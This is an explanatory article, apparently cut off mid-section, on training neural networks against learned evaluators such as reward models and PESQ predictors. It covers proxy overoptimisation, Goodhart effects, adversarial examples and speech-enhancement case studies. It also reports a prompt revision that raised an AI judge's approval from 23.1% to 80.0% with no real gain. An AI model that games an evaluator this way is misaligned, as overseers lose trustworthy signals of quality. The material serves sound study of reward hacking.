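# Training a neural network against a learned estimate of its own quality, and how the estimate gets exploited

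## Training a network on a learned score instead of the true one

Engineers often train one neural network to raise a score that a second network predicts. They do this when the quality they care about is too slow or expensive to measure at every training step, or comes in a form that training cannot use. For example, a speech enhancer can learn from predicted listener ratings, and a chatbot from predicted human preferences. The second network is a *learned evaluator*, a model fitted to data to predict the true score. Depending on the field, it is also called a reward model, quality predictor, critic or surrogate loss. The method has had large successes. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits one version of it with the success of ChatGPT. The method's characteristic failure is that the predicted score keeps rising while real quality stalls or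 falls. This happens because every learned evaluator is wrong somewhere, and training tends to push the first network toward outputs whose predicted scores are too high.

### Losses, gradients, and objectives that lack them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and usually written together as θ. It computes an output y from an input x, such as a cleaned-up recording, a label, or a paragraph of text. Training needs a *loss*, a single number that is small when the output is good and large when it is bad. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, computes the loss again on fresh examples, and repeats this many thousands of times.

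All of this depends on the loss changing smoothly when θ changes a little, and many of the things people want to optimize don't behave that way. One example is a classifier's error rate, the fraction of examples it labels wrongly. A tiny change to one weight almost never flips a label, so the error rate usually stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a label does flip, the error rate jumps, and at the jump it has no gradient. Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme (2019) point out in *Learning Surrogate Losses* that most of the usual measures of classifier quality have this step-like shape. Edit distance, the number of letters one must add, delete or substitute to turn one string into another, has a related problem because it changes only in whole steps. In *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning*, Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler (2026) encountered the same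 plateaus with rainfall maps, using a measure that counts separate patches of rain above a threshold.

Human judgement supplies no gradient either, and it costs money. *From Evaluation to Optimization* (Tsao, 2025), a review of speech quality prediction, describes listening tests as the most accurate measure available but expensive, slow and prone to bias. For language models, Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Physical experiments have the same two drawbacks. Measuring the real return of a robot controller (the total reward it collects over a run) requires running the robot, and the result is a number without a gradient.

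The older way around the problem is to design a substitute for the metric by hand. Cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a classifier for giving the correct label a low probability, has long stood in for the error rate. Another option is to replace a hard threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. Quarenghi and colleagues point out that a steep curve stays close to the real metric but has almost no gradient, and that making the curve gentle enough to have a usable gradient makes it resemble the metric less. Someone also has to derive a new substitute for each metric, and when the score comes from a human listener, there is no formula to smooth.

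### Fitting an evaluator, then training against it

The alternative is to learn the substitute from data, which takes two steps.

1. Collect a set of outputs, obtain the true score of each, and fit an evaluator that predicts the score from the output.
2. Train the network to raise the evaluator's prediction.

In an example from Tsao, researchers who wanted to restore speech muffled by face masks recorded masked speakers, had listeners rate the recordings, and fitted a predictor to the ratings. They then trained an enhancement network to maximize the predicted rating of its output.

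Some notation will be useful throughout. Let r(y) be the true score of a single output y, and r̂(y) the evaluator's prediction of it. Averaging over the outputs that the network produces with parameters θ (E stands for the average) gives

J(θ) = E[r(y)]  and  Ĵ(θ) = E[r̂(y)].

J is the *true score* and Ĵ is the *proxy score*. The error is e(θ) = Ĵ(θ) − J(θ), which is positive when the evaluator overrates the network. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so its error has the opposite sign. A loss is a score with its sign flipped, so lowering a predicted loss is the same as raising a predicted score.

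Engineers can fit the evaluator once and keep its weights fixed while the network trains against it. This is a *frozen evaluator*. They can instead score the network's newest outputs during the run and fit the evaluator again, which makes it a *refreshed evaluator*.

In language modelling the evaluator is usually a *reward model*: a model, fitted to judgements of outputs, whose score serves as the reward in further training. The judgements are mostly comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on one. Lambert gives the standard recipe. The builder takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r̂. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then modelled as

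P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model treats the probability that one answer is preferred to another as σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's and e is here the base of natural logarithms. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. Fitting minimises −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)) over the collected pairs. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

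Newer *generative* reward models write a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the development of reward models from the scalar models of 2017 to these generative ones, and cites recent findings that a model can give unreliable reasons for a correct verdict.

Learned surrogate losses show the two steps in a setting where the true score is easy to check, because a computer can calculate it exactly. The evaluator built by Grabocka and colleagues predicts the error rate from a batch of 100 predictions and their correct labels. Their algorithm alternates three updates of the classifier with ten of the evaluator. Across nine datasets, the learned loss gave a lower error rate than plain cross-entropy on five, the same on one and a higher one on three. The largest reduction was from 4.8% to 0.7%, and the increases were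 all under half a percentage point. Continuing to update the evaluator mattered a good deal. On Susy, a large particle-physics dataset, the classifier's error rate was 20% with these updates. It was 46% when the researchers fitted the evaluator to randomly generated labels and predictions and then froze it, which is about as bad as answering "no" every time.

Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, did the same for edit distance with networks that read words in photographs. They trained a reader with cross-entropy for 300,000 steps, then for another 20,000 against a refreshed evaluator. The total edit distance fell from 260 to 157 on one test set and by at least a tenth on the other six. A more elaborate reader gained less on most sets, and on two sets the share of words it read correctly fell slightly even though the edit distance improved. In one variant,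 they fitted the evaluator only to the reader's own outputs. It matched the true edit distance closely, but training against it did not improve the reader.

### Three ways to raise the proxy score

*Direct gradient training* passes gradients back through the evaluator itself. If the output y is a smooth function of θ, the chain rule gives

∂Ĵ/∂θ = E[ ∂r̂/∂y · ∂y/∂θ ].

The factor ∂r̂/∂y is the evaluator's slope, the rate at which its score changes with the output. The factor ∂y/∂θ is the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. Suppose a network with one parameter computes y = θx, with x = 2 and θ = 1, so y = 2 and ∂y/∂θ = x = 2. If the evaluator's slope at y = 2 is 0.5, then ∂Ĵ/∂θ = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Raising θ by 0.1 moves the output to 2.2 and raises the proxy score by about 0.1. This calculation doesn't use the true score, so training moves the output in whichever direction raises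 the proxy score.

This route requires the most access, because the engineer needs the evaluator's weights. The evaluator must also be differentiable, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists as the main limit on the method's use. The network's output must change smoothly with θ too. Sound waves and pixels can, but text can't, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list, so a small change in θ either leaves the token the same or switches it to a different one.

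A *policy gradient* gets round this by treating the network as a source of random outputs, where p(y; θ) is the probability of producing y. The proxy score is then the sum of p(y; θ) r̂(y) over all possible outputs. Only p depends on θ, and ∂p/∂θ equals p · ∂log p/∂θ, so the gradient turns into an average over samples:

∂Ĵ/∂θ = E[ r̂(y) · ∂log p(y; θ)/∂θ ].

In practice, one draws some outputs, scores them, and changes θ so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Older names for this method include REINFORCE and the likelihood ratio estimator, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) records. The method needs only the number the evaluator returns, so the evaluator can even be a step function. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the gradient estimate is noisy because it uses the score of each sample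 and ignores how the score varies around it. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from each score, such as the batch average, which reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

A policy gradient never uses the evaluator's slope, but this only partly protects it from faults in that slope. Asadulaev and colleagues restate a result for networks whose output is a computed value plus random noise of a fixed shape. If the evaluator is smooth, the policy gradient for these networks equals, on average, the direct gradient with the evaluator's slope averaged over the noise. The policy gradient therefore follows a smoothed version of the same estimate, r̂. The smoothing may remove a narrow spike in r̂, but it will not remove a broad region of overrated outputs. The exact result does not cover text, where the outputs are discrete.

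*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the system, scores them and keeps the one with the highest r̂. It uses no gradient and leaves the weights unchanged, so J and Ĵ here refer to the selected outputs. The pressure increases with n, from none at n = 1, because a larger n reaches further into the outputs that the evaluator rates most highly. Tsao describes a similar method in speech enhancement, in which several specialised networks each clean the same noisy recording and the system keeps the version with the best predicted quality. Fine-tuning the network on the selected outputs turns best-of-n into rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

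Best-of-n only needs the evaluator to rank answers correctly, whereas a policy gradient also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *RRC* (2026) compares a generative and a conventional reward model, both trained from the same small language model on the same preference data. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores were used for reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to noise in the score, which in that setup was the probability the model gave to its own verdict and so partly measured its confidence.

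### Evaluators that read outputs and evaluators that read weights

Every evaluator so far scores an output, such as a recording or an answer, with no information about the network that made it. An evaluator can instead take the network's weights θ as input and predict J(θ). Its training examples are whole networks, each paired with a measured score, such as a thousand controllers with the return each one earned. Direct gradient training then takes a shorter calculation, because ∂Ĵ/∂θ can be computed by differentiating the evaluator alone, without going through the network's output.

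An output-reading evaluator's score can rise only if the network's outputs change, and a person can judge any output that looks suspicious. With a weight-reading evaluator, optimisation can move θ in any direction that raises the score, whether or not the network behaves any better. Each labelled example also requires a full measurement of a network, and even a small network has thousands of weights, so the examples cover very little of the space of possible weights.

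### When a rising proxy score stops meaning better quality

Because Ĵ = J + e, any gain in the proxy score Ĵ is the sum of the changes in the true score J and the error e. The central question is when a rise in Ĵ no longer indicates a rise in J. *Exploitation* means raising Ĵ by increasing the error e, and *overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which Ĵ still rises while J falls.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Wang and colleagues give a more specific account for learned evaluators. They argue that a high proxy score does go with real quality early in training, but that stronger optimisation then moves the network toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator has little basis for scoring them. This account is consistent with measurements of language models in which true quality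 rose and later fell, and with a case in speech enhancement where a network learned to produce sounds that a quality predictor overrated.

The effect can occur without a large model. *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a network with random weights as the true metric, fitted a surrogate to a limited number of its values, and then adjusted data to lower the surrogate, which made the true metric worse. A surrogate fitted to rank outputs correctly, without matching the metric's values, did much better. A random network is about as hard to imitate as a metric can be, so this toy case shows that the failure is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is. On real tasks, the paper's ranking surrogates helped even when frozen, though the gain was small in image classification, where a standard network's accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark rose from 76.5%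 to 76.8%.

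## Why an accurate predictor can still give bad gradients

An evaluator can predict quality accurately on every example its builder tests and still be a poor objective to train a network against. Tests measure its typical error on typical outputs, but optimisation depends on its error at the particular outputs the optimiser reaches. Direct gradient training also depends on how that error changes as the output changes.

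### What a small error guarantees

Suppose that r̂(y) lies within ε of r(y) for every possible output y. Let y* be the output with the highest true score and ŷ the output with the highest proxy score. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ r̂(y*) − ε ≥ r(y*) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no output has a higher proxy score than ŷ. The true score of ŷ is therefore at most 2ε below the best possible. If predicted listener ratings were never off by more than 0.1 points, the recording with the best predicted rating would have a true rating within 0.2 points of the best possible. The argument also covers training that stops early. If the final output has a higher proxy score than the first one, its true score is at most 2ε lower than the first one's.

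A large error can be harmless too if it is the same for every output. Wahi (2026) points this out for best-of-n in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The loss from trusting the evaluator is at most its error at ŷ minus its error at y*, so only differences in error between outputs matter. The loss can reach the 2ε limit only if the evaluator overrates ŷ by ε and underrates y* by ε.

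Fitting an evaluator to data does not provide such an ε, because it reduces only the average error over the collected examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average error of 0.01 can come from an error of four points on one example in 400. The average also does not limit the error on outputs unlike those in the data.

Suppose, for example, that each output is a single number y with true score y − 0.1y², which peaks at 2.5 when y = 5. The evaluator is the straight line that best fits examples with y between 0 and 1, which is r̂ = 0.9y + 0.017. Its error on those examples is at most 0.017. Because the line slopes upward, training always increases y. As y goes from 5 to 10, the proxy score rises from 4.5 to 9.0 while the true score falls from 2.5 to zero.

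### Selection favours overrated options

A learned estimate can mislead even among outputs that the data cover well. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, which is 0.85 too high. This gap shrinks when the options differ in true value. It averages 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1, and 0.07 when they differ by 3, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their table, which had originally given 0.22 for the first case.

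The bias does not depend on bell-shaped errors, because the average of the highest estimate is always at least as large as the highest average estimate, a case of Jensen's inequality. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses this inequality to explain why a decision that looks best on the available data tends to do worse on new data, and relates the effect to overfitting.

Best-of-n is the same situation with more options. Suppose true quality across a network's outputs follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the evaluator's error follows another, independent of quality. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each makes up half of that score,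 or about 2.3, even though the average error over all 1,000 outputs is about zero.

| Outputs drawn | Proxy score of the chosen output | True score of the chosen output | True score if the evaluator were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between proxy and true score widens with every row, but the true score never falls. This kind of independent noise makes the proxy score too optimistic and wastes part of the search, but it does not produce overoptimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that errors with more frequent extreme values can produce it.

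A statistician who knows the size of the noise can correct the forecast. In this example, the best guess of an output's true score is half its proxy score. But halving every score doesn't change which output ranks first, so the correction makes the forecast more accurate without improving the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in randomised experiments and finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate value for the winner or the smallest loss from choosing wrongly.

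Accounting for the evaluator's error can change which output to choose when the evaluator is noisier for some outputs than for others. Suppose output A scores 4 and its error has a standard deviation of 1, while output B scores 5 and its error has a standard deviation of 3. The best guess for A's true quality is 4/(1 + 1) = 2, and for B's it is 5/(1 + 9) = 0.5. An engineer who sees only the scores would pick B, even though the best guess is higher for A.

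### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

Direct gradient training follows the evaluator's slope, and a score can be nearly right while its slope is badly wrong. Let the true score be r(x) = x, with a slope of 1 everywhere, and let the evaluator add a fine ripple:

r̂(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

The evaluator's values are never off by more than 0.01, but the slope of the ripple is 10·cos(1000x), so the evaluator's slope swings between −9 and 11. It is negative at about 47% of all points, and a gradient step from any of those points goes the wrong way.

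The steepest slope of a ripple in the evaluator's output is proportional to the ripple's height times its frequency, but a loss that compares values penalises only the height. Low, closely spaced ripples can therefore be steep while adding almost nothing to the training loss. More data helps only if the examples are much closer together than the ripples. Even if two examples are 0.001 apart and each is predicted to within 0.01, the average slope between them can be wrong by up to 20.

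The 2ε bound still limits the damage here. Gradient ascent with very small steps stops at the nearest crest of the ripple, less than 0.007 away, so it gains almost nothing and loses at most 0.02. A policy gradient would do much better because of its smoothing. Output noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would flatten the ripple almost completely and leave the true slope of 1. Wrong slopes on their own mostly waste effort, but they do harm when they lead the network to outputs where the predicted values are also badly wrong.

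Robot control offers a formal version of this point. There the evaluator is a critic, which predicts the return that will follow from taking action a in the current state. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, proved that for a controller without randomness

size of the error in the controller's gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) · E[size of ∂e/∂a].

Here L limits how fast the controller's actions can change with its weights, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The bound contains the slope of the critic's error, not the error itself. Critics were then trained to get the slope right. On simulated robots, this method learned at least as fast as three standard methods over the first 100,000 steps on every task. Training on slopes alone tended to get stuck in useless solutions, so a penalty on value errors was still needed.

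*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) gives an example simple enough to plot. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and it earns a reward of 1 only in a narrow band around 0.5. The true score is flat almost everywhere, but the standard critic's estimate had irregular slopes across the whole range that did not match the reward. The ranking surrogates of Huang and colleagues had a similar defect. Their slopes changed so quickly that gradients vanished or exploded until the researchers added a smoothness constraint.

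Engineers who search for new materials or molecules with a fitted model face the same problem. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang et al., 2024) derives a bound on the quality of the final design from how closely the model's gradient matches the true one. Scarce data make the match worse. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran et al., 2026) fitted a model to up to 8,000 samples of a known four-dimensional function and found that its gradient error rose markedly with fewer samples.

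### Why many dimensions favour the gradient

Real outputs have far more than four dimensions. Take outputs with n = 10,000 coordinates, such as greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, and an evaluator whose error is linear:

e(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

with each weight w drawn from a standard normal distribution. Now change every coordinate by the same small amount s, either up or down. If coin flips decide the directions, most of the contributions cancel. The error typically changes by about s√n = 100s, and it falls as often as it rises. If each coordinate instead moves in the direction given by the sign of its weight, every contribution is positive. The average size of a weight is about 0.8, so the error rises by 0.8 × 10,000 × s = 8,000s. That is 80 times the typical change from coin flips, with no coordinate moving any further. The ratio is about 0.8√n, so it would be 8 for 100 coordinates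 and 800 for a million.

Random search cannot close this gap. The best of a million steps with randomly chosen signs gains about 4.9 times the typical change, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of signs gains the full 80 times. A gradient finds that pattern in one calculation. This accounts for a large part of the difference in optimization pressure between best-of-n and direct gradient training.

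The false share of a step's gain also depends on the slope of the true score. Suppose the true score has a slope of 1 in just 20 of the 10,000 coordinates and no slope in the others, while the evaluator's error has a slope of 0.05, up or down, in all of them. In a test with random steps of 0.01 per coordinate, the true score typically changes by 0.045 and the error by 0.05. Changes in the proxy score then have a correlation of 0.67 with changes in the true score, which looks usable. But a step that moves each coordinate by 0.01 following the sign of the evaluator's gradient raises the proxy score by about 5.2 and the true score by about 0.2. An ordinary gradient step moves each coordinate in proportion to its slope, so it moves furthest in the 20 coordinates that affect the true score. Even so, only about 44% of its gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score.

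### Adversarial examples in classifiers

Researchers first noticed the power of such small, coordinated changes when working with image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy and other colleagues had discovered these examples shortly before Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the work in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. People could not tell some of the altered photographs from the originals, and the same altered image often misled several classifiers with different designs and training data.

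Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small input changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear functions, not because they are too irregular, as researchers first suspected. Their argument used the sum over coordinates described above. Their attack moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction of the gradient's sign. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a stronger network's to 89.4%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images left the stronger network's error rate between 86% and 90%, whereas training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. Random noise was a poor defence because it almost never lines up with the gradient.

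*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later complicated the linear explanation. It examined networks built from many linear pieces and found that the straight line from an image to its adversarial version passes through many pieces, more than lines in random directions do. A network is therefore not linear over the distance of an attack. The argument from dimension still holds, because it only needs the slope to keep roughly the same direction along the line.

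Other explanations are geometric. In high dimensions, even a small region of misclassified inputs can lie close to most other points. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out in certain ways, and a proof that they are avoidable if each class occupies a compact enough region. Natural images may well occupy such compact regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain the adversarial examples seen in practice.

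In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, a standard network's set for a class such as "cat" had about 3,060 dimensions, while real images of one class had about 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension comes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the ones that resisted attack better had sets of lower dimension, although the best still had about 250. This is a correlation, so low dimension could be a result of robust training and not the cause of robustness. Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

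One experiment optimized images against CLIP, a learned evaluator that scores how well an image matches a caption. Natural images score about 0.3 against a vague caption that fits them, and random noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise, gradient ascent on the pixels found images that scored above 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to a person. The method worked equally well with a caption made of random letters.

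### One input or many

Each of those images came from a search over the pixels of one image. Engineers use the same approach when they optimise a single molecule or robot body against a fitted model. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain that this often fails because valid designs occupy a small part of a high-dimensional space, and any overestimate outside that part leads the search toward designs that are poor or do not work at all. Such a search can exploit any flaw in the evaluator near its path, even one that exists nowhere else.

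A network that trains against an evaluator has less freedom, because one set of weights produces the outputs for every input and each update averages the gradients from many inputs. Suppose the evaluator has a different flaw on each of 10,000 inputs, and the gradients from these flaws point in unrelated directions. They mostly cancel, and their average is about a hundredth the size of a single gradient. If a flaw moves the weights in the same direction on every input, averaging doesn't shrink its gradient. Training is therefore more likely to exploit flaws that work across many inputs.

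Linear errors are flaws of this kind. If the error is w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, the same small shift raises the proxy score of every output by the same amount, and a network can very easily learn to add a fixed shift. Flaws that vary with the input are harder to learn, but a large network can pick up one that depends on the input in a regular way, and a network that sees the same few inputs thousands of times can learn a separate trick for each.

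Shared flaws also appear when engineers optimise a language model's prompt, its standing instructions, instead of its weights. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt that told the model to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Best-of-n, by contrast, chooses afresh for every input, so it can benefit from a flaw peculiar to one input, provided that one of the n samples happens to exploit it.

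A shared flaw does more damage because it affects every output. It is also easier to find, since a person who reviews a few dozen outputs has a fair chance of noticing the same odd feature recurring.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link to the goal.

The *regressional* effect is the optimizer's curse. When a measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It rates this effect the easiest of the four to handle, because the Bayesian shrinkage described above deals with it.

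The *extremal* effect appears when optimisation leaves the region where the measure and the goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In one, the fitted relationship was only an approximation that held locally, like the straight line fitted to y between 0 and 1. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument was built to measure. CLIP's high scores for noise are also extremal. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal effect tends to appear suddenly. Wrong slopes and high dimension, which aren't separate categories in this scheme, help explain why gradient training can reach the extremal region so quickly, sometimes through changes too small to see.

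In the *causal* effect, someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Wahi's prompt fits this description. A judge's preferred vocabulary may well accompany sound explanations in ordinary answers, but supplying it did not make the system better at finding defects. Best-of-n is less exposed to this effect because it only chooses among answers the model already gives, whereas training can change one feature without changing the others that used to accompany it.

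The *adversarial* effect requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example is the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An attacker who alters a photograph to get it past a filter is another example. Gradient descent has no goals, so most exploitation of a learned evaluator is extremal or causal, even where it relies on the same weaknesses as an adversarial example. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that it is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. The objection matters for trained networks because Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the case where a regulator gives an agent the measure as its goal and the agent's optimisation then causes a regressional or extremal failure. Training on a proxy score fits that description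 if the network counts as an agent, but the errors and the arithmetic are the same whether or not it does.

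## A full case from speech enhancement

Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings of speech. Researchers in this field have documented exploitation unusually thoroughly because they can compare a learned evaluator with an exact formula, and the formula with human listeners. The formula, PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), takes a processed recording and the clean original, matches their timing and loudness, and converts both into a form modelled on human hearing. It then uses the remaining differences to estimate the rating listeners would give. Wideband PESQ scores run from about 1 to 4.6.

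The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, made PESQ an international standard in *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001). It deleted the standard as out of date in January 2024 in favour of a successor, POLQA, but enhancement researchers still rely heavily on PESQ. They cannot train a network through the original formula because some of its steps have no usable gradient.

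Let r(y) be the listeners' rating of a recording y, q(y) its PESQ score, and r̂(y) a learned evaluator's prediction of PESQ. The evaluator's error as a guide to human hearing then has two parts:

r̂(y) − r(y) = [r̂(y) − q(y)] + [q(y) − r(y)].

The first bracket is the *evaluator-to-metric gap* and the second is the *metric-to-human gap*. Training can exploit either gap. A computer can calculate the first for any recording that has a clean original, but measuring the second takes a listening test.

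### Quality-Net, a frozen evaluator

Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, built an evaluator called Quality-Net. It takes two spectrograms (charts of a sound's energy at each frequency and moment), one of the degraded recording and one of the clean original. The researchers mixed 300 spoken sentences with ten kinds of noise at five levels to make 15,000 noisy recordings. They trained Quality-Net to predict the real PESQ scores of these recordings and of versions cleaned by an existing enhancement network.

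They then froze Quality-Net and attached it to the output of an enhancement network that had already trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the mean squared error (MSE) between its output and clean speech. The second stage of training minimised (1 − r̂)², with the scores rescaled so that 1 was the best possible PESQ.

The researchers took two precautions. The enhancement network produced only a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each point of the spectrogram, so it could turn down parts of the noisy recording but not add new sounds. They also limited Quality-Net's slope so that a small change in the spectrogram could not change the score much.

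On Voice Bank, a public collection of noisy speech, average PESQ rose from 2.529 with MSE training alone to 2.713 with Quality-Net, while a standard measure of intelligibility hardly changed. On a second dataset, PESQ rose from 2.467 to 2.569. Fifteen listeners compared pairs of recordings from that dataset and clearly preferred the Quality-Net versions, so at this stage a higher PESQ score did go with better sound.

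Fu and colleagues found that the improvement came within the first few weight updates, while the gradient still pointed in the right direction. After that, Quality-Net's predictions kept rising while real PESQ fell. They attributed this to Quality-Net's training data, which contained no speech from the updated network, so its predictions for that speech were unreliable. They compared the result to adversarial examples.

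Neither precaution prevented the failure. A limit on slope restricts how much the error can grow in one step, but errors from many steps in the same direction add up. A network can still produce unfamiliar sounds by turning down the wrong parts of a recording. The gain therefore depended on stopping training in time, which an engineer can only judge by checking the real PESQ scores.

### MetricGAN, a refreshed evaluator

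A computer can calculate PESQ at any time, so the evaluator can be updated during training. *MetricGAN* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) retrained it throughout the run, in rounds of three steps.

1. The enhancement network cleans some noisy recordings.
2. The real PESQ formula scores the results, and the evaluator trains to predict those scores.
3. The evaluator's weights stay fixed while the enhancement network trains to raise the predicted score.

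The next round starts with the network's new outputs. In step 2 the evaluator minimises

(r̂(clean) − 1)² + (r̂(output) − q(output))²,

where q is PESQ rescaled so that its maximum is 1. The first term teaches the evaluator to give a clean recording the top score. The name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a second network learns to label examples as real or generated. MetricGAN replaces those two labels with a PESQ score.

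This evaluator only has to be accurate near the network's current outputs. Suppose it overrates a new kind of distortion. The enhancement network moves toward that distortion, but in the next round the real formula gives those recordings low scores. The evaluator learns to predict lower scores for them, and the gradient changes direction. Refitting would also help the straight line that was fitted to y between 0 and 1 in the previous section. If an engineer kept refitting it around the current y, it would flatten as y approached 5, and training would stop near the true peak.

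On mixtures with heavy noise, the same enhancement network reached an average PESQ of 2.133 with MetricGAN and 2.033 with a conventional loss. A policy gradient that used real PESQ scores and no evaluator reached 2.098, but it needed a network already trained conventionally. Fifteen listeners again preferred the PESQ-trained version to the conventional ones.

MetricGAN scored 2.86 on Voice Bank, compared with Quality-Net's 2.713, but this difference is a poor measure of what refreshing contributed because the baseline score also rose. A similar network trained with plain MSE scored 2.529 in the Quality-Net paper and 2.71 in a later paper by some of the same researchers.

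*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) stored the enhancement network's earlier outputs and mixed some of them into each round of evaluator training. PESQ was 2.82 without stored outputs, 3.02 when each round reused 10% of them, and 3.05 with 20%. Larger shares brought no further gain. According to the researchers, an evaluator trained only on the newest outputs becomes worse at predicting PESQ for older ones, which makes its gradient less accurate. Patel and colleagues' text reader did not improve when its evaluator trained only on the reader's own outputs, which is consistent with this explanation. With a more flexible mask as well, MetricGAN+ reached a PESQ of 3.15.

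A refreshed evaluator can be useful even when its predictions are not very accurate. In *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet*, Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021) switched between training the enhancement network and training the evaluator after each full pass through the training data. Shortly before this alternating stage, the evaluator's average error on enhanced speech was about 0.3 PESQ points, yet the stage still raised PESQ by about 0.1. This is possible because an error common to all outputs does no harm. Stability was a bigger problem. The same team's earlier system, which mixed real and synthetic recordings in small batches, was prone to instability during training and brought no PESQ gain on synthetic test data. The new version averaged its gradients over a whole pass before each update, so the enhancement network's weights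 changed only 13 times.

### Training on the PESQ formula itself

All of these methods treat PESQ as the target, but the ITU designed PESQ to assess telephone systems, not neural networks that can produce almost any sound. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a network is trained to maximize PESQ alone. The paper used torch-pesq, a slightly modified, differentiable version of PESQ, instead of a learned evaluator, so the gap between evaluator and metric was small from the start.

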